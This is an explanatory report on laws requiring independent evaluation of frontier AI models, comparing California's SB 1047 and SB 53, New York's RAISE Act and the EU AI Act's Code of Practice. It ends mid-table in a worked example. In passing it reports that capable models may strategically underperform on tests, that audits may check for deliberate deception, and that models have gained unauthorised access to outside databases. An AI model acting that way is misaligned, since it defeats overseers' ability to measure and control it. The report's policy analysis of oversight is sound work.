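# Laws that require more independent evaluation of AI models as their risk rises

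## What outside assessment is and how a legal duty can grow with risk

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. American lawmakers call these frontier models and usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. The abilities that make the models useful to a biologist or a programmer could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and a model might do serious damage that nobody intended. In response, developers have written rules, known in American law as frontier AI frameworks, for finding, measuring and reducing these dangers. They have mostly checked their own work.

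Outside assessment is any examination of a developer or its models by people who do not work for the developer. The European Union and the state of Illinois require some form of it, and bills pending in Congress and in the Massachusetts legislature in December 2026 would do the same. The usual argument for it is that developers have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release while competing on speed and market position, which puts its safety staff under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders may also know things the company's staff do not. Their assessments may still be poor, because tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build, as *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by staff at the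 Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, notes.

### Three kinds of assessment

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*, another CDT publication, that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although checking whether a company meets a defined requirement differs from judging whether its safeguards are adequate. To see the difference, suppose a developer promises in its framework to test how much every new model could help someone make a biological weapon before releasing it, and to add safeguards if that help would be substantial.

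A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised. The auditor asks for the test records, confirms that staff tested the version customers received and finished before the release date, and looks for evidence that the developer added any safeguards it promised. She may never use the model herself. A developer that promised to ask the model twenty multiple-choice questions passes the audit if it asked all twenty.

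In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether twenty multiple-choice questions could have revealed a danger. She might object that such questions measure the model's recall and not its ability to give practical help in a laboratory, or that a determined user could get round the safeguards in an afternoon. Much of her evidence still comes from the developer, but she can conclude that the developer's promise was too weak.

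In a model evaluation, outsiders run their own tests. Biologists, for example, question the model with its safety filters off to learn what it can do, and again with the filters on to learn what an ordinary user could get out of it. They learn about that model but rather little about the company. Even a bad result does not show that the developer broke a promise. The evaluation also does not cover the developer's other models and internal tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can find the flagship product well controlled while missing something riskier elsewhere in the company.

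A weakness of compliance audits is that they depend on how the company worded its promise. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies' frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely, so an auditor has few specific claims to verify.

Opinions differ on whether the same people should do all this. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris separates generating facts, such as test results, from analysing evidence. He doubts that any one organisation should do both, because the skills seem so different, and finds it odd that widely cited papers, such as *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, do not separate the two. That paper calls for both in a single audit, with a lead auditor that brings in subcontractors for the skills it lacks. In a statute, the word "audit" may mean any of the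 three kinds of assessment, and a developer can pass one and fail another.

### Assessment without a mandate

Outsiders examine frontier models even where no law requires it, but developers choose the assessors and negotiate what they may see, how long they have and what they may publish, mostly in confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues add that an assessor who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

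On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord also doesn't define who qualifies to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. She heads a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a stake in stricter rules, but the gap is real and would let two developers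 keep the same pledge with reviews of very different rigour.

A statute can settle these terms, but it may do so badly. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Triggers, and where they mislead

Lawmakers may want outside assessors to test the dangerous models, but nobody can tell how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. They therefore use a trigger, a measurable fact that brings the duty to be assessed into force. The usual triggers are training compute, revenue, spending and tested capability.

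Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before the model exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it lets them easily identify models in advance. But compute is a weak sign of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a less direct one. The European threshold is 10^25 operations and the usual American one is 10^26, a tenfold gap which suggests that neither marks a natural boundary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts most of the criticism but argues that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well.

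Training compute is most misleading when a model gains ability from something other than training. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both methods use computing power when the model is run, which is called inference. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference at inference. The second model would fall below both the European and American thresholds. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening, but that a regime cannot rely on them alone.

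In March 2025, Toby Ord noted in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that many methods of scaling up inference reached a plateau that only substantial further research could raise, though this may since have changed. To cover models trained to benefit from heavy inference, he suggested adding a second, much lower compute threshold.

Changes in training have already caused a similar problem. The first "reasoning" models owed much of their strength to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards good answers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model thresholds proposed at the time would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier, and that regulation should apply to the company instead of the model. California's 2025 frontier AI law has since closed part of this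 gap. It counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's training total, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains.

Revenue is even easier to verify, since large companies report it anyway, but it measures a company's size and ability to pay for compliance, not how dangerous its models are. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the state's bill to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, the threshold had risen to $500 million by September to address opponents' concerns. A young company with large investors and no sales could train a very capable model and stay below both thresholds.

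A spending trigger would catch that company because it is based on what a developer spends to build its models. But as methods improve, the same ability costs less to build, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering abilities it once covered. The total also depends on which salaries, failed experiments and chips the rules include.

A capability threshold is the trigger most directly tied to the danger itself. The duty would begin when a test shows, for instance, that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. But if the developer runs that test, its own result determines whether outside assessment happens at all, and weak testing can prevent the duty from taking effect. Some abilities appear only under skilled and patient questioning, and Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to become more likely to underperform strategically on tests. General benchmarks can also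 miss danger, since a specialised system can score poorly on them and still be dangerous in its own field.

Lawmakers often combine triggers. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, which exempts small firms from them, even one with a dangerous model. Any threshold also means that a company just above it must meet all the requirements while one just below has few. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics have called this a regulatory cliff. Brundage and colleagues accept that some error in both directions is unavoidable. They mainly ask that regulators be able to change the threshold, because a measure that works today may not work in a year.

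### How a duty can grow

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote to inform the state's legislation, says that good regulation imposes obligations in proportion to risk. A single threshold does this only crudely. It places no duties on developers below it and the same duties on all those above it, whether a developer's model barely crosses the line or used a hundred times the compute and has just shown real skill at designing pathogens. A rising duty has further steps above the entry point, or depends on what the last assessment found. The steps still have to be tied to something connected with danger. If a company's audits become stricter as its sales grow, the duty rises with revenue, which may not match the risk.

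Legislators can tighten the rules on outside assessment in five ways as a model's risk rises. The simplest is to require outside assessment only for stronger models and let developers assess weaker ones themselves. Some companies already do roughly this by choice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a model's closeness to capability thresholds among the factors that shape which outside assessments a developer commissions.

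Assessments can also differ in frequency. An annual visit is suited to checking things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release. It is less suited to checking models, because developers often change them and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

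The kind of assessment that is possible depends on the assessor's access. An assessor with an ordinary customer's access can evaluate a model's answers but cannot audit whether the developer follows its own internal rules. That audit requires records and interviews, and studying the model's inner workings requires access to the model itself. Each increase in access also exposes more of what the developer wants to keep secret or secure.

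Independence is a matter of degree too. Bogen looks at whether the developer controls which systems are reviewed, which questions assessors may ask and what they disclose. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping where auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They mention payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy as alternatives, but do not yet recommend one.

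In their own proposal, several of these rise together. They set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see and do | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Query several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; read a small set of internal documents | Achievable, with early pilots done |
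| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Study key systems more deeply; read logs and decision records; interview staff across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Inspect the inner workings of all models; examine any area of concern | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspect training data and hardware; visit at short notice; several independently selected teams check for deliberate deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

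Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the few most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The last column shows a problem for laws whose requirements rise steeply with risk. If a statute's top tier had required AAL-4 at the start of 2026, no auditor could have provided it.

The AAL scale measures confidence in a report but doesn't cover the consequences of a bad one, which are the remaining thing a legislature can raise. The mildest law lets the developer read the findings and do as it likes. A stricter law might require that the findings be published or sent to the regulator, or that the developer fix problems by a set date or pay a fine. The strictest law stops the release after a bad finding. Consequences need not increase along with the other requirements. A law could send highly independent assessors into a company every month and still let the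 developer ignore their findings.

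## American audit clauses proposed and removed, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a successor bill after legislators had removed a similar clause. New York's legislature also dropped an audit requirement from its own bill in 2025. Both states now require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither requires an outside audit.

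### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also applied to any company that further trained such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

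From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to retain an independent auditor each year to check that it had met these duties. (Amendments proposed in a California Assembly committee had put the start at 2028.) The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and followed a state agency's rules. Its signed report would have had to cover the steps the developer took, any failures to comply, and whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. The developer would then have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted version. Auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly would have risked fines of their own, up to $10 million for a set of related violations.

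This was formally a compliance audit, but it would have been hard to carry out without some judgement of adequacy, because the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to put "appropriate safeguards" in place. An auditor who confirmed that a developer had asked its model the twenty multiple-choice questions it promised would still have had to decide whether twenty questions amounted to reasonable care. To prevent vague promises, the bill also required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them.

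The audit did not become stricter as risk rose, however. Every model above the threshold would have faced the same yearly check.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model doing the simplest task would have faced the same strict standards as one doing something dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

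Newsom was right that compute and cost are weak signs of danger, but his objection concerns which models a law should cover. It applies equally to every duty in the bill and gives no reason to think an audit would be useless for the models the bill covered. He did not mention the audit in his veto message. He also set the objection aside exactly a year later, when he signed a law with the same compute threshold. That law replaced training cost as the second test with company revenue, which is, if anything, a worse guide to what a model can do.

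### How SB 53 gained an audit and lost it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with the motto "trust but verify".

The group called third-party risk assessment essential. It argued that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they cannot fully understand such a new technology alone. It said outsiders could test models at a larger scale, because thousands of people are willing to do so. Their diversity would help find blind spots, and they could be independent. The group pointed to the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted lasting harm from its products. It thought outside assessment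 could have given policymakers solid evidence in time to limit the damage.

The group described something rather different from a yearly audit. It contrasted true third parties with "second-party contractors" and valued outsiders for having no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has both kinds of ties. An audit clause could therefore carry out only part of the group's advice, though that part was the easiest for a legislature to draft.

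Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0. As it stood on 8 July 2025, it required large developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, but it had no audit clause. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared unaudited disclosure to letting students grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to an amendment that required annual independent audits from 2030.

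The delay was meant to give an audit profession time to grow. Commenters on the working group's draft had complained that the field was immature, lacked standards and struggled to get access to models. The committee accepted these criticisms but saw them as a reason to require audits. It argued that government should encourage useful markets that would not develop unaided, and that a requirement with a known date would give auditors four years to prepare. The argument has some merit, since few firms will train specialists for work that no customer has to buy. But 2030 was a cautious date even for a simple check. Six months after the committee made this argument, Brundage and colleagues judged that limited audits lasting a few weeks were already achievable.

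The new audit was also narrower than the one in SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the draft's official digest, which describes a report on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. The auditor could also consider whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions, but the bill set no standard of reasonable care for judging it. The developer would have kept the full report, and the Attorney General would have received a high-level summary within 30 days. SB 1047 would have made a redacted copy of the whole report public.

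The audit clause had been removed from SB 53 by 5 September 2025. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the removal first among more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Several of the other changes also reduced what outsiders could learn or do.

| | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed on 29 September 2025 |
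|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| What a developer publishes about outside testers | How much access they had and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | A summary of how far they were involved |
| Outside assessors who report concerns to the Attorney General | Protected | Outside the bill's whistleblower rules |
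| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The changes in the third and fourth rows have had less attention than the loss of the audit, but they matter almost as much for outside assessment. Under the July text, a reader could have learned that a developer gave its testers three days with the model and forbade them to publish. Under the final text, the developer can report only that outside evaluators took part. An evaluator who finds something alarming also has less legal protection for reporting it. The California Assembly's September analysis notes that the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, which left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection under those rules.

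The bill's penalties also became less tied to danger. The July version sorted violations into tiers, treating honest mistakes that endangered nobody most lightly and knowing violations that created a danger of death or catastrophe most severely. The final version has a single maximum penalty, and the amount depends on "the severity of the violation". It also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

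The concessions may not have given opponents what they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the September text unless legislators amended it further. They complained that it exempted smaller companies with powerful models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how capable a small company's models could be. They also quoted the working group, which had warned against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom had made much the same point in his veto. Yet the legislature had just raised the revenue threshold fivefold, which exempted more companies.

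### What the enacted law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places a few duties on every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. When it releases a new model, a frontier developer must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

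Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They have three further duties that bear on outside assessment:

- They must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It has to describe how they approach ten subjects, one of which is "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards.
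- When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

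The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers.

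A company with $2 billion in revenue that has just trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could comply without any outside evaluation. Its framework could explain that its own staff run every safety test and that it will bring in outsiders only if its head of safety sees a need. On release day, it could publish a summary of the staff's tests and state that no third-party evaluators were involved. It would also send its quarterly summaries to the state. The committee's description supports this reading, because it says developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

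A competitor's framework might promise that independent biologists will test each new model for two weeks before release. If the competitor cuts the test to three days to meet a launch date, it breaks the law and the first company does not, even though the competitor has had more outside scrutiny. Its lawyers would then have good reason to suggest a vaguer promise next time. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.05% of revenue for a company of this size, so the competitor might worry more about the damage to its reputation.

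The law has two tiers of duties, and a developer reaches the upper tier by earning more revenue, not by building riskier models. A developer may choose to set several levels of danger in its framework, with stricter safeguards at each, and to promise more outside testing at the higher levels. The legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but only in the findings at the start of the bill, which impose no duty.

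### New York's RAISE Act

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York was then weighing its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early version required independent audits, but New York's legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, citing an earlier print of the New York bill, called the audit requirement "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills and gave it as a reason to add an audit to SB 53. When the California Assembly compared the bills again in September, its analysis no longer listed an audit among the differences.

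The New York bill was still stricter than SB 53 in other ways at that point. It gave developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in December 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California law as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some New York legislators proposed outside verification again in a separate bill in 2026.

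### The case for disclosure first

Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave the fullest defence of the bill's approach. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly analysis, the company argued that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the prescriptive technical rules of SB 1047. The leading developers already voluntarily published safety frameworks and test results. Anthropic feared that they would cut back as competition grew, and thought a legal duty would remove the advantage of doing so. The company had an interest in a law that required what it already did. Still, a developer can drop a voluntary framework at any time, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to keep one and to publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

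Another argument is that legislators did not yet know enough to write good audit rules. If they had written the wrong tests into law, auditors would have spent years carrying them out. Published frameworks let the state see what different developers do before it chooses a standard. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly favours a limited law, but adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether it keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

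Critics reply that disclosures prove little unless someone checks them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It also quotes the working group's view that "transparency alone is insufficient", since tobacco companies distorted public understanding even though evidence against them was available.

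The critics seem mostly right. The Attorney General can compare a developer's framework with its release report and see if the developer promised an outside test but reported none. But those documents don't show whether the developer's staff tested the right version of the model, asked hard enough questions or left out a bad result. The Attorney General would have to learn that from a journalist or an insider, or have a strong enough suspicion to open an investigation.

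The final law makes insiders a less dependable source of information than the July draft would have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a faked test can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law. But that law protects reports of illegal conduct, and a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law or any promise in its framework.

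Disclosure still has value as a first step, because a published framework gives an auditor something definite to check. The weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't go on to require audits. The July version would have required them from a fixed date, but the enacted law leaves that to a future legislature.

### The law's first year

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. It found that several dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed had since been documented. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

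Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, and note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that automates AI research. California still has to settle some basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

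Some of the contributors were judging an approach they had helped to create. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group, helped write the study and has since joined Anthropic, which backed the bill. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Their call for stronger assessment carries more weight because they had little reason to exaggerate the law's shortcomings. Their involvement is also a reason to check one of their more generous claims, that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". SB 53 itself gives no agency the power to test a model or send in an auditor. The state receives incident reports and summaries, and it can sue.

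California has since begun to build the auditing profession that the 2030 date was meant to allow time for. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations from January 2027. These private assessors will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. Developers will therefore find it easier to choose a credible assessor, but they can still forgo an outside assessment and report that no third party was involved.

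## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, 2024 to 2026

While California's legislature was adding and dropping audit clauses, the European Union was writing its own rules on outside testing. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them but lets developers do so themselves. Developers who sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a new model before release, subject to two exemptions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model itself, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access.

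### Which models the Act covers

The Act addresses systemic risk here, meaning large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable general-purpose models. The term is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws because it includes threats to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing for them takes time, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with no sales that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European rules, though not under any of California's.

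A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will, which may be before training ends. In the notice, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. A developer might show, for instance, that a training run went badly and that the model scores far below the leading ones on every relevant test. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the systemic-risk category, which is sensible when nobody outside the company has yet tested it.

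The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the criteria include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. The Commission could therefore designate a model like the one in Ansari's example, which gains its ability by reasoning for longer and stays below 10^25, but only after someone notices that the model is dangerous. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation.

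### Who does the testing under the Act

Article 55 sets out the main duties of developers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They must also evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. Article 55 does not require the evaluators to be independent (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a developer could comply using only its own employees. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as one option alongside internal testing.

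The Act provides for independent evaluation only when the Commission intervenes. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would normally start by demanding documents, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of enforcement. *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

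*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled the details less than two weeks before enforcement began. The European Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work). It can have the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see which tests the evaluators run. When it picks an expert, it must consider any ownership, management or staff that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no part in choosing one.

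Few outside assessors have had access this deep on terms the developer did not set. But the Commission decides when to use the power, and the Act sets no schedule, so a developer could release ten models without the Commission evaluating any of them.

### What the Code adds

The Code turns the general duties of Articles 53 and 55 into specific commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. One of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53.

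One guiding principle of the Safety and Security chapter is proportionality, so assessment should be more thorough where systemic risk is greater, especially in how much detail the developer documents and reports. The developer must also divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. It must describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require.

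The promise to use outsiders is in Appendix 3.5. It applies during the full risk assessment that a developer must finish before it puts a model on the market, and in practice it works like this:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
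2. For each risk, the developer's own staff evaluate the model, and the developer checks whether an exemption applies. If none does, independent external evaluators must test the model for that risk too.
3. The developer looks for evaluators who qualify. They need significant expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models and sound information security. If they will see commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them.
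4. It gives them adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
5. The evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up under attack. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without their permission.
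6. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. It explains why it chose these evaluators, attaches any reports of theirs that are available, and describes whether and how their findings affected its decision to release the model.

Four weeks of access to the model, with safeguards on and off, roughly matches AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance. The Code goes beyond AAL-1 in places. It mentions access to a model's internal activity, which Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, but only "as appropriate".

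The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It does not forbid the developer from paying the evaluator, and it sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one developer. A testing firm probably qualifies if that share is small, but probably not if the firm depends on the developer's contracts to stay in business. The developer still chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator still has an incentive to be lenient.

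A year after the Code appeared, the AI Office was still working out how to define the qualifications for external evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the report on the discussion that the Office later presented. Until the Office settles on firm criteria, each developer has a lot of room to decide which evaluators qualify.

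Appendix 3.5 requires an outside model evaluation, but companies may do the other two kinds of assessment, the compliance audit and the adequacy assessment, themselves. At least every 12 months, developers must review whether they followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate, and their own staff may carry out the review. The Code calls for external assurance for the company's board only "as appropriate", and for outside security reviews mainly where the company lacks the expertise. The AI Office reads the results, so it is in effect the outside auditor.

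### The two exemptions

A developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, called the safe reference model. The older model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know the older model well enough to compare the two, which the Code assumes if the developer built it. There must also be no other reason to think the older model's risks unacceptable.

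The developer then has to show three things about the new model. First, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant state-of-the-art tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The tests can be quick, but the developer must leave a wide margin for error and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the older model later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

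This exemption is a reasonable way to save scarce evaluators for models that bring new dangers, but the reference model may itself never have had an outside evaluation. It may date from before July 2025, or its developer may have used the other exemption. Reference models from before July 2025 matter less each month, since few new models from leading developers will be as weak as those of early 2025. It is also unclear whether a model that had no outside evaluation can become the reference for its own successor. If it can, small changes from one model to the next could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation. The requirement to foresee no material increase in risk limits this, but the developer decides whether its own model meets that requirement.

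The second exemption covers a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then rely on internal tests alone, but must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office.

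That exemption responds to a real shortage of evaluators, but under the Code it does not depend on whether the developer offered attractive terms. A developer that offered low pay and set strict limits on publication might attract no suitable applicants, and could then truthfully report that it had failed to appoint anyone. The AI Office could object that the search was not serious, but it would have to examine the terms closely to know.

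### One model that qualifies and one that does not

Suppose a developer released Model A in autumn 2026 after a full assessment. Outside teams tested it for biological and cyber risks, the developer judged both risks acceptable, and the AI Office received the report. In spring 2027 the developer wants to release two successors. Model B is a smaller, cheaper version of A. For Model C, the developer trained A further to work on a computer by itself for a day at a time.

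| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
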